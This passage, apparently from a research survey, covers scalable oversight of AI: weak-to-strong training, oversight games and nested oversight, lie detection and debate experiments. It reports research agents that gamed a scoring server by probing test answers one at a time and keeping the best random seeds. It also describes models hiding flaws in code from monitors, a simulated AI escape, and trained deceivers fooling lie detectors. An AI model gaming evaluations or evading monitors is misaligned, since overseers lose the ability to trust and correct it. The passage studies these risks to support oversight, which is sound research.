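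Let $L$ be the teacher's squared error as a fraction of the error from always answering zero. The student's error is at least $L^2$, no matter when training stops. For targets of a single degree of complexity, such as a purely quadratic function, stopping at the right time gives an error on the order of $L^2$. With 100-dimensional inputs, a quadratic target and a million neurons, the teacher's error is on the order of 1/100 and the student's is on the order of 1/10,000.

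The student learns the strongest patterns first. The teacher's mistakes are in weaker patterns, near the limit of what the teacher can represent, so for a while the student has learned the target but not the mistakes. If training continues, it learns the mistakes too and ends up no better than the teacher.

An infinitely wide student with correct labels would have no error, so the bound also limits the share of the gap that any student can recover, measured in squared error:

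$$\text{PGR} \le \frac{L - L^2}{L} = 1 - L.$$

A teacher with an error of 0.01 allows up to 99% recovery, one with an error of 0.5 at most 50%, and one with an error of 0.9 at most 10%. In this model, weak-to-strong training therefore helps most when the teacher is already good. As tasks get harder for a fixed teacher, the maximum recovery shrinks towards zero.

The student can do worse when the target has several components. Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which the teacher learns a large quadratic component but is too narrow to learn a small fourth-degree one. The teacher's total error is small, but nearly all of it comes from the missing component, and the student can't improve on it by more than a constant factor, whenever its training stops. In another example the teacher can learn both components, but by the time the student has learned the small one, it has also copied some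 of the teacher's mistakes on the large one, so its best error is of order $L^{5/3}$.

All these theorems concern formulas that Oliveira and Paquette expect to describe the networks accurately. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it. The students also learn everything about the target from the teacher. A pretrained language model already has a great deal of knowledge before it is trained on any labels, including some that its teacher lacks, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes weak-to-strong gains partly to such complementary knowledge. This is the best reason to think that the limit might not apply to real students.

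Choosing when to stop training is also hard in practice. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best point according to the correct labels raised recovery by 15 points over training to the end. Stopping according to the weak labels captured only about a third of that gain. The confidence reward, which needs no correct labels, made the choice matter less. With this reward and a large gap between teacher and student, stopping by the correct labels beat stopping by the weak ones by only about 5 points.

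### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly show that the size of the gap between teacher and student matters. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trained models on the preferences of other models and found much larger improvements when teacher and student both had 7 billion parameters than when a 1.5-billion teacher trained a 7-billion student. It also reports that larger students gain more, but its example compares a 7-billion student trained by a 3-billion teacher with a 3-billion student trained by a 1.5-billion teacher, so the larger student also had a larger teacher.

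Combining teachers can help. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined weak models from the Pythia family and recovered more of the gap for nearly all teacher-student pairs, except where the models were too small to learn anything useful. In some yes-or-no tasks, the student recovered the whole gap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses cases where the data is unfamiliar to the teachers. The student learns which teachers to rely on as it trains, starting with the examples on which they all agree.

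Weak teachers can also help in pretraining. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), students that learned partly from smaller models became better at downstream tasks and at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text. On text like their training data, larger students benefited less, and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, did worse with every smaller teacher than with no teacher.

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and researchers have adapted weak-to-strong training to this method. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small teacher model before and after such training and rewards a large student model for changing in the same direction. This improved students that were already better than the teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*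 (2026) uses the teacher's change only to strengthen updates that an automatic checker already supports, and reached higher scores than existing methods with fewer updates. Neither method trains the student to match the teacher's answers, but both depend on checkable answers somewhere in the process, and oversight is hardest on tasks that have none.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested how models learn from scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards based on their own judgements. The training reward rose for a long time in models that later did well on new problems, but levelled off quickly in those that failed. The failed models' written reasoning often didn't justify their correct answers, a sign that they were memorising. To succeed, models first had to be trained on worked examples of reasoning.

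### AI agents that search for better methods

The largest reported recovery comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which nine Claude agents raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 23% to 97%. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The agents worked mainly on predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR.

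Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and their final recovery was lower, although still almost three times the human result. A prescribed sequence of research steps also made them less effective.

Several of their methods rely heavily on what the student already knows:

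- One method, with 93% recovery, looks inside the student for a direction that separates statements from their opposites. It gives more weight to training examples where that direction agrees with the teacher's label, then adjusts the student until its preference stays the same when the two answers swap places.
- Another, with 78%, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects them using the student's own preferences.
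- A third, with 75%, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best match the way the student groups similar texts.

The 97% figure probably overstates how well the methods work in general. Because the agents had unlimited submissions, they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Some retrained with many random seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the results where it detected cheating and tried the two best methods on new tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the student's initial guesses were much poorer.

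The label-correcting method needs the student's knowledge to be accessible, which may also explain why it failed at production scale. When Wen and colleagues used it to train Claude Sonnet 4, the base model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was too crude, because it allowed the model only a one-token answer and no reasoning.

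### Copying the overseer, serving its intent and reporting knowledge

Burns and colleagues want the student to learn what the supervisor intends without copying the supervisor's mistakes. One objection is that a student could succeed at this and still not report what it knows. Suppose an overseer asks whether some code is safe. The student could predict the overseer's verdict. Theorists call a student that does this a human simulator. It could instead give the answer it thinks best serves the overseer's aims, which might be a reassuring one. Or it could report a flaw it has found that the overseer would never notice. On a test with known answers, the second and third strategies usually give the same answer, so a high PGR doesn't show which of them the student has learned.

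Burns and colleagues found some evidence that students do not simply copy their teachers. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although their training rewarded agreement. But the difference between small models and people matters most here, because a model pretrained on human writing may well find a person's errors easier to predict than a small classifier's.

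They also tested whether the knowledge is present inside the student. A linear classifier trained on the student's internal activity and the correct labels averaged 72% accuracy. After the student had trained on weak labels, a new classifier of the same kind reached 78%, compared with 82% for fully training the student on correct labels. Training on weak labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internals, even though some of those labels were wrong. However, the classifier still needed correct labels, which an overseer lacks.

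Another reply is to do without the overseer's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) did this on a task at which pretrained models are much better than people. The method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while people would score an estimated 60%. It fails if the model has no reason to pick out the intended concept. When the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. The model could not infer that preference from what it knew about poetry, so someone had to supply it.

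Models can also pick out the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines data in which another feature is more prominent to the model than truth. Earlier work had shown that contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction separating statements from their opposites, can find such a feature instead. The agents' 93% method starts with the same search, then uses the weak labels to decide which end of the direction means "true", to weight the training examples and to train the student initially. If the most prominent direction were "what a well-informed person would believe", comparing the student's answers with the overseer's labels would do little to reveal the mistake.

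### Recovery as a rate

Suppose the overseer's ability stays fixed while models improve. If recovery is a constant share $\rho$, each extra point of ceiling performance gives the student $\rho$ extra points. Here $\rho$ corresponds to $k$ in the opening section, the oversight that comes with each unit of capability. If recovery changes with the gap $g$, the student instead gains $\rho + g\,d\rho/dg$ points for each extra point of ceiling performance, and this gain can be zero or negative.

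| Gap in points | Constant 50% recovery: gain over teacher | Shortfall from ceiling | Recovery halves when the gap doubles: gain over teacher | Shortfall from ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 35 |

With constant recovery, weak supervision keeps pace in the sense that the student always covers the same share of the gap. The unrecovered part still grows in points as the gap widens. To hold it steady, either the overseer must improve as fast as the model, which is the original rate condition, or recovery must rise, for example from 50% to 75% and then 87.5% as the gap doubles twice. If recovery halves each time the gap doubles, better models bring no improvement under weak supervision. If it falls faster than that, a stronger student performs worse than a weaker one would have with the same teacher.

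The experiments show most of these patterns. Recovery rose with the student's size on the language datasets, but in chess it fell steeply enough that students' accuracy levelled off and may have begun to decline. In reward modelling it stayed near 10%, which would mean that the overseer's supervision fails to elicit about nine tenths of each improvement in the model. These trends may not continue. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so on an easy test the gap between the models' scores stops growing even if their general abilities continue to diverge.

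Better methods can change the trend in PGR as well as its level, as the confidence reward did for large gaps. But developers need correct labels to calculate PGR, both to train the ceiling model and to score the student. For work that no person can evaluate, they would have to extrapolate from tasks that people can check. Recovery in the existing experiments varied too much between kinds of task for that extrapolation to be safe.

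## Scaling experiments with games between overseers and stronger systems

A student in a weak-to-strong experiment has no reason to mislead its teacher, but an overseer may also face a system that is trying to get past it. The result then depends on the skill of both sides. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured both skills in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play oversight games, in which one model plays the overseer and another tries to fool or escape it.

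### Two scores for each model

Engels and colleagues rate the players on the Elo scale. If the overseer's score is $E_G$ and the overseen system's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Each model gets two scores per game, one for each role, because a model that is good at spotting lies may be poor at telling them. The models play both roles against one another, and a fitting procedure finds the scores that best reproduce the observed win rates. An overseer whose score equals its opponent's has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 200 points raises that chance to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%.

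These scores give the two sides a common unit, which Sienicki and Sienicki's subtraction lacked. In a given game, 100 extra points multiply either side's odds of winning by about 1.8. But the scores apply only to that game, and they don't measure how much damage a loss would do.

### From general ability to skill in a game

To find out how oversight scales, Engels and colleagues compare each game score with a measure of general ability. They use the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expect the relationship to have three parts. Models below some level of ability can't play the game at all, so their scores are equally low. Above that level, skill rises with ability, and eventually it stops rising because nobody can play any better. With $g$ for general ability, the curve is

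$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\min} & \text{if } g \le g_1,\\ E_{\min} + m\,(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2,\\ E_{\max} & \text{if } g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

The slope $m$ is the number of game points that come with each extra point of general ability.

Engels and colleagues first tested this curve on Counting-to-21, a game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns counting upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying only "1" and then ending each turn on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game. Weak models often failed to make legal moves, stronger ones improved steadily, and the best played perfectly, so all three parts of the curve appeared. A few of the less capable models did not fit the curve for the first player. Engels and colleagues suspect this is because Arena ratings reflect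 how much people like a model's answers as well as its ability.

For the oversight games, the study compared a straight line with versions that add a floor, a ceiling or both, and chose among them using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The models ranged from a small Llama model rated 1103 to the version of ChatGPT-4o available in early 2025, rated 1377.

### The four games

In Mafia, one model plays five villagers and another plays a single Mafia member whose identity the villagers don't know. The Mafia member eliminates a villager each night, and during the day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. Both sides' skill rose roughly linearly with general ability, and the villagers' skill rose faster. Engels and colleagues tested only this set-up and warn that the slopes might change with more Mafia members or extra roles such as a doctor.

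In the debate game, one model argues both sides of a question over three rounds, and the overseer is a judge who has to pick the correct side without seeing the source text. The questions came from four datasets, 20 from each. On all four, judges with greater general ability did better, while debaters' scores stayed roughly flat as their general ability increased. Stronger models may still be better at misleading people, because they may argue both the true and the false side more persuasively, and the two improvements could cancel out in the judge's win rate.

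In the code game, the overseen model has to hide a flaw in a correct solution to a programming problem. The altered code has to pass the existing tests but fail on one particular input, and the overseer has to recognise that something is wrong. Overseen models had lower scores than overseers, but their scores rose faster with general ability. Nearly all of that rise came from more capable models producing a working flaw more often. Their working flaws were no more likely to escape detection than a weaker model's. Their scores could therefore level off once they produce working flaws almost every time, unless they also start to hide them better.

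In the last game, a fictional company's AI tries to win trust and escape while a monitor tries to contain it. Each simulated month, both submit five actions to a narrator, which describes what happens and eventually declares a winner. The overseer's skill rose faster here too. The online summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* adds that the escaping side also improved, though its scores fit a straight line less closely. The narrator was always the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the game rewards plans that this model judges effective, which may not be the plans that would work.

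### When oversight improves with scale

On the sloping parts of the curves, the overseer's lead is

$$E_G - E_H = (a_G - a_H) + m_G\,g_G - m_H\,g_H,$$

where $g_G$ and $g_H$ are the two sides' general abilities, $m_G$ and $m_H$ are the slopes, and $a_G$ and $a_H$ set the starting levels. If both sides improve equally in general ability, the overseer's lead grows exactly when

$$m_G > m_H.$$

This rate condition compares how much skill each side gains from the same general progress. If the two sides improve at different speeds, the condition becomes $m_G\,dg_G/dt > m_H\,dg_H/dt$. If the overseer gains 1.5 game points for each point of general ability and the overseen system gains 1, the overseer can keep its lead while its general ability grows only two thirds as fast. A human overseer whose general ability stays the same gets no benefit from a steep slope, and falls behind as the system improves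 whenever $m_H$ is positive.

The comparison of slopes depends little on how well Chatbot Arena measures ability. Stretching or squeezing part of the Arena scale would change both slopes by the same factor, so the same curve would still be steeper at any given point. By contrast, the conclusion of the race model discussed earlier could reverse if oversight were measured as $S^2$ instead of $S$. The estimates below do depend on the Arena scale, because distorting it would change what a gap of 400 points means.

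### Nested scalable oversight

When the capability gap is too large for one overseer, a chain of overseers might cover it in stages. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Amplification also uses each system to help supervise its successor.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the chain works is the product of the chances at each step:

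$$p(n) = \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, and $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the game scores of the overseer and the overseen system at each one. The result depends on two gaps between the first overseer and the final system. The general gap $D$ is the difference in their general ability. The domain gap $d$ is the final system's game score minus the first overseer's. If both slopes are 1 and the steps are equally large, the product simplifies to

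$$p(n) = \left(1+10^{(d-D+D/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

Suppose the general gap is 400 points and the domain gap is 0. In a single step, the two players have the same game score, so the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. With two steps, the overseer first faces an intermediate system that is 200 points more capable. This system's game score is 200 points lower than the final system's, so the overseer leads by 200 points and wins 76% of the time. The intermediate system then oversees the final one with the same lead, so both steps succeed with probability $0.76^2$, or about 58%.

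| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 360 | 89% | 31% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer but add contests that an overseer could lose. In this example, an overseer's chance of winning a step cannot exceed 91%, because its lead is only 400 points even against a system of equal general ability. For games that favour the overseer very strongly, Engels and colleagues prove that the best number of steps approaches $D\ln 10/400$, or about one for every 174 points of general ability.

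The example heavily favours the overseer. If the two sides had equal game scores at equal ability, the domain gap would also be 400. A single step would succeed 9% of the time, and two steps only 6%. Splitting the gap into steps doesn't help in a game where the overseer has no advantage at equal ability.

With equal slopes, the chance of success also shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. If the overseer keeps its 400-point advantage at equal ability, the best chain for a gap of 800 has four steps and succeeds 33% of the time, which is the square of 58%. For a gap of 1,600, the best chain succeeds 11% of the time. Each step carries the same risk, so a chain across a large enough gap will almost certainly fail even if oversight keeps pace at every level.

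A steeper slope for the overseer changes this. Suppose the slopes are 1 for overseers and 0.5 for overseen systems, each step covers 200 points, and the first overseer would lead a system of its own ability by 400. The first step then succeeds 85% of the time, the second 91% and the third 95%. The risk of failure falls so quickly that even an endless chain would have a 68% chance of success, provided the straight lines continue forever. A fast-falling hazard allowed lasting survival in the growth models in much the same way.

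One of the paper's results is that, for a fixed domain gap, a larger general gap makes nested oversight easier. This doesn't mean that smarter systems are easier to oversee. If a much smarter system is still no better at the game, the game must favour overseers more strongly, which leaves more room for intermediate steps.

### Success at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues then applied the formula to the curves from their own games, ignoring any floor or ceiling. The final abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives the chance of success at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game.

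| Game | Side whose skill rose faster | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Code inspection | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | Overseer | 9.4% |

The debate result looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Since the debaters' scores barely rose with ability, the estimate changes little with the capability gap, so it is not evidence that debate lets weak judges supervise very strong models.

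The escape game satisfies the rate condition but still has the lowest estimate, because the estimate also depends on the starting level. In the code game, where the overseen system has the steeper slope, two steps work best over an intermediate range of capability gaps. At larger gaps, where oversight is hardest, a single step works best and nesting no longer helps.

For reliable oversight, an overseer would need a large lead on this scale, about 800 points to win 99% of games and 1,600 to win 99.99%. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US requirement that nuclear reactors have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year. The Elo formula could fit ordinary win rates well and still be badly wrong about failures this rare.

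The paper calls the probability of losing control of a superintelligence the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton's reputed estimate of the chance that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. PC Gamer reported that Max Tegmark, one of the paper's four authors, had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. The failure rates in the code and escape games are close to that figure, but the paper doesn't offer them as an estimate of the constant, which it says would require more realistic games.

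### The control half-life

Even a small chance of failure becomes serious if developers have to take it repeatedly. Suppose that a new round of nested oversight happens once every interval $\tau$, that it fails with probability $p$, and that any failure causes a permanent loss of control. The chance of still having control after time $t$, and the time until that chance falls to one half, are

$$P(t) = (1-p)^{t/\tau}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

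With one round a month and a 1% chance of failure in each, the half-life is 69 months, or 5.7 years. With a 10% chance, it is under seven months. To reach a half-life of a century, developers would need to keep the chance of failure per round below about one in 1,700. Holding a round every two months would double each half-life.

The formula treats $p$ as constant and the rounds as independent. If the gap between overseers and new systems widens, $p$ rises and the real half-life is shorter. When the failure rate is uncertain, using its average in the formula understates the chance of keeping control. Suppose a method is equally likely to never fail or to fail in 20% of rounds. The average failure rate is 10%, for which the formula gives a 28% chance of keeping control through 12 rounds. The actual chance is 53%, because there is a 50% chance that the method never fails.

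### Other games and newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the four games with newer models, and the strongest model in the experiments is now several generations old. Other work is relevant to parts of the result.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) rated ten models separately on each side of six hidden-role games. In The Resistance, where players try to keep hidden saboteurs off their teams, GPT-5-mini scored 1296 at detecting saboteurs and 1076 at playing one. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 603 and 1050. The stronger model was 693 points better at detection but only 26 points better at sabotage, which is the pattern an overseer would want. But the comparison exaggerates the trend, because these two models had the highest and lowest detection scores. Some models were also relatively better at deception and others at detection, even within the same game.

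*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) also gave language models separate Elo scores for deceiving and detecting, using another game with hidden saboteurs. Its summary suggests that frontier models win more because they are better at deception, not detection, which is the opposite of the Mafia experiment's conclusion. Because such similar games produced different results, there is little basis for assuming that either slope will be steeper in real oversight.

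A model's score also depends on how well it prepares. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play ten practice games of Werewolves, a relative of Mafia, and write itself a strategy guide. With the guide, its win rate as the werewolves rose from 37% to 67%, or about 215 Elo points, without any change in its general ability. The villagers' guide raised their win rate from 63% to 72%, or about 70 Elo points. The method did little in the two other games they tried, but the Werewolves results show that a score from a single prompt can understate what a model could do.

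General ability may not even predict skill well. In *SocialGym*, ratings in the hidden-role games correlated strongly with scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests, but ratings in the economic games hardly did. In bluffing games, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters ranked third of the ten models, while the 27-billion-parameter version came last.

### Prompted and trained deceivers

Engels and colleagues instructed their models to deceive. They would have preferred to train them to, but many were proprietary and they couldn't retrain them. A model instructed to lie for one conversation may be easier to catch than one trained to lie.

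*Did you lie?* (2026) gives some evidence that this difference is large. Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, four kinds of lie detector worked better on more capable models. On those results alone, oversight would get easier as models improve. But the detectors did much worse on models trained to deceive than on the same models prompted to deceive. The models also weren't told to hide their lies from a detector that reads their written reasoning, which more capable models might do better.

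Prompted deception can get harder to detect as models grow. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen model as judges against the same four sizes as deceptive agents. The judges' accuracy fell substantially as the agents grew, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. Larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. In the code game, by contrast, better models wrote more working flaws but didn't hide them any better. The Qwen judges also saw as many honest records as deceptive ones, so they couldn't succeed by treating every record as suspicious.

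### Extending the lines

The models in the four games span 274 Arena points. Even if a chain started with the weakest model, a system 400 points stronger would be 126 points above the strongest one tested. Starting with a better overseer requires extrapolating even further. The online summary extrapolates well beyond 400 points, reporting that the chance of success quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, nearly four times the range tested.

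Elo scores can sometimes support this kind of forecast. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted Elo curves to agents trained in two video-game environments and used the curves to predict the results of training with ten times more compute. The predicted win rates were off by about 6%, and Elo extrapolated better than the agents' average reward. But those curves related skill to training compute in a fixed environment, with no overseer changing alongside the agents.

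*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives a reason to distrust a straight line for the overseen side. It studies how the effort needed to keep a risk below a fixed level grows with model size $N$. If the total effort is a sum of parts that grow at different rates, the fastest-growing part eventually dominates, so measurements on small models underestimate later growth. Suppose the effort is $N^{0.5} + 0.01N^{1.5}$. It grows roughly as $N^{0.5}$ near $N = 1$, in proportion to $N$ near $N = 100$, and almost as $N^{1.5}$ near $N = 10{,}000$.

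Oversight games could behave the same way if an overseen system has several ways to win. A tactic that almost never works for today's models, but improves quickly with ability, would barely affect the fitted slope. A single exponent can hide such a change, as in Canale's measurements of Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew with parameter count $N$ as about $N^{0.48}$ overall, but nearly in proportion to $N$ at the largest sizes.

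### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that steps fail independently. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and acknowledge that dependence between steps could compound errors or reduce them. In the equal-slope example, four steps succeed 52% of the time if failures are independent. If the same hidden circumstance decided all four, the chain would succeed 85% of the time, the same as one step. Adding steps would then always help, and there would be no trade-off to determine the best number.

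Dependence could also make the chain much worse. A system that deceives its overseer becomes the next overseer, and it might approve a successor that is also inclined to deceive. The product formula already counts the first deception as a failure of the whole chain, but developers wouldn't know about it, so they would keep extending the chain based on false approvals.

The formula also assumes that a system becomes trustworthy once its overseer wins, which none of the games tests. An overseer that finds a hidden flaw in a model's code has prevented one bad outcome and learned that the model is dangerous to rely on. Before using that model as the next trusted overseer, developers would have to retrain it and check that the retraining had removed its tendency to deceive, not just taught it to avoid the flaws that overseers can find.

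## Experiments on how well weak judges and critics assess strong models

Most overseers judge whether an answer is right, often with help from other AI systems, rather than compete in a game with a winner and a loser. Several groups have measured how much that help improves their judgments, and some have also varied the strength of the judge, the debaters or the critic.

### Sandwiching

A test of oversight needs an overseer who knows less than the model, but somebody still has to know the correct answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design that researchers now call sandwiching. They pick a task on which a model is better than its overseers but worse than experts. The overseers try to get correct answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check those answers against the experts'.

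In an early test in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had participants answer questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. The questions came from MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about long passages that participants had too little time to read properly. With the model's help, participants did better than either they or the model did alone.

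Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and offered a less encouraging explanation. On the MMLU questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. A participant could beat both the model's score and their own unaided score by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Someone who knows 40% of the answers, working with a model that gets 70% of the rest right, scores 82% without evaluating any of its arguments. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the same strategy scores only two points higher than the model alone.

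### Debate and hidden information

In the first debate experiments with people, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer reading comprehension questions from QuALITY. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about passages that the human judges could see only in short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

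In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% when they had neither the passage nor any arguments. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but stronger consultants made them less accurate. Judges agreed with a strong consultant more often, whichever side it argued.

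The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak model judges on mathematics, coding, logic and images as well. Debate still beat consultancy, but when judges could see everything the debaters saw, it did not consistently beat having the judges answer alone. Stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy less than in Khan's study.

When a passage is hidden from the judge, a debater can close the gap by quoting it. If the answer depends on whether a character left before midnight, the honest debater can quote the sentence that gives the time, and the judge understands it as well as the debater does. In a hard programming problem, the judge has all the text but can't see what follows from it, so an argument helps only if it leads to steps the judge can check. The experiments with the largest gains are therefore the least informative about a capability gap, because their judges would have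 done well if allowed to read the passage.

### Beating simple deference

Consultancy is also an odd baseline, because few real systems are wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues truthfully told their participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people discussed hard two-option questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

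In the second study, participants searched the internet to check the model's longer answers, and one group also had the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues link this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

A judge who adds something to a mediocre model can subtract from a good one. Suppose a model answers two-option questions correctly with probability $a$, and the judge overrules a share $c$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones. The final accuracy is $a(1-f) + (1-a)c$, which is higher than $a$ only if

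$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

To improve on the answers of a model that is 75% accurate, a judge must overrule wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. For a model that is 95% accurate, the ratio must exceed 19. A judge who overrules 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones raises accuracy from 75% to 81% with the first model, but lowers it from 95% to 92% with the second.

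A judge who only just improves on deference will keep doing so only if the ratio $c/f$ grows at least as fast as the odds that the model is right. This condition is too strict if missing an error is worse than a false alarm. A developer who suspects a backdoor can ask for a second look instead of reversing the verdict.

### Rewarding honesty

A judge can also be accurate without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever the model chooses to argue. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school maths problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time, so this judge would also be right over 90% of the time.

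They propose measuring how much a model gains by telling the truth. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and $p_F$ the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model argues for that instead. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F.$$

If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is 0.29. A model that gains as much from lying as from honesty has no incentive to be honest, however accurate the judge is on average.

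The experiment used 100 school maths problems, GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, and five versions of the stronger side, two of which had a calculator. It scored the protocols with a variant of the measure that equals twice $p_T - p_F$. Debate gave the truth an advantage of about 70 percentage points, compared with 62 for the judge's own opinion and 61 for a single argument. Consultancy, in which the judge also asks questions, gave only 14 to 18, so this judge did worse after talking to a persuasive consultant than when it relied on its own opinion.

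Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also plotted the honesty advantage against how well each model scored with the judge. The slope was positive for all four forms of debate, which they take as a sign that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve. The evidence is thin, because the slope for a single argument was steeper than for any form of debate, and the slopes for consultancy ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Also, when two identical models debate simultaneously, $p_F$ equals $1-p_T$, so both axes come from the same verdicts and the slope doesn't show a trend against an independent measure of capability.

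### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without hidden information. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of it, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend something it considered false. The score weighted correct and incorrect solutions equally, and the baseline was the same procedure without a critic.

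| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model's lead in problems solved alone | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 8.5 | 7 to 14, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 8.7 | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 13.2 | −0.2, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 31.7 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 50.0 | 14.0 |

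The capability gap alone does not predict the gain, since two code pairings with almost the same gap gave different results. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts. With one, it summarised the critic instead, and did its own checking in at most 31%. These conditions are well supported but still a guess, because they rest on only five pairings.

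Where debate worked, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's, and almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's verdict. Every improvement in the critic therefore also improves oversight as long as the critic stays honest, and the critics in these experiments had no reason to mislead anyone.

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work whose flaws were harder to point out. Whether critics keep up depends on the difference between these two trends, and the five pairings don't measure that difference.

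Critics can be weaker than the model they help. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a critic that solved 40% of the 60 problems from two years of a mathematics contest raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%, equivalent to solving two more problems. *RefCritic* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter critic to assess larger models' solutions to similar problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the critic improved one model's result by 1.5% over a simple majority vote. Models that criticised their own solutions gained little, and sometimes did worse than the vote. All these tasks have checkable answers, and neither experiment shows how the benefit changes as the gap in ability between critic and model widens.

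### Changing the judge

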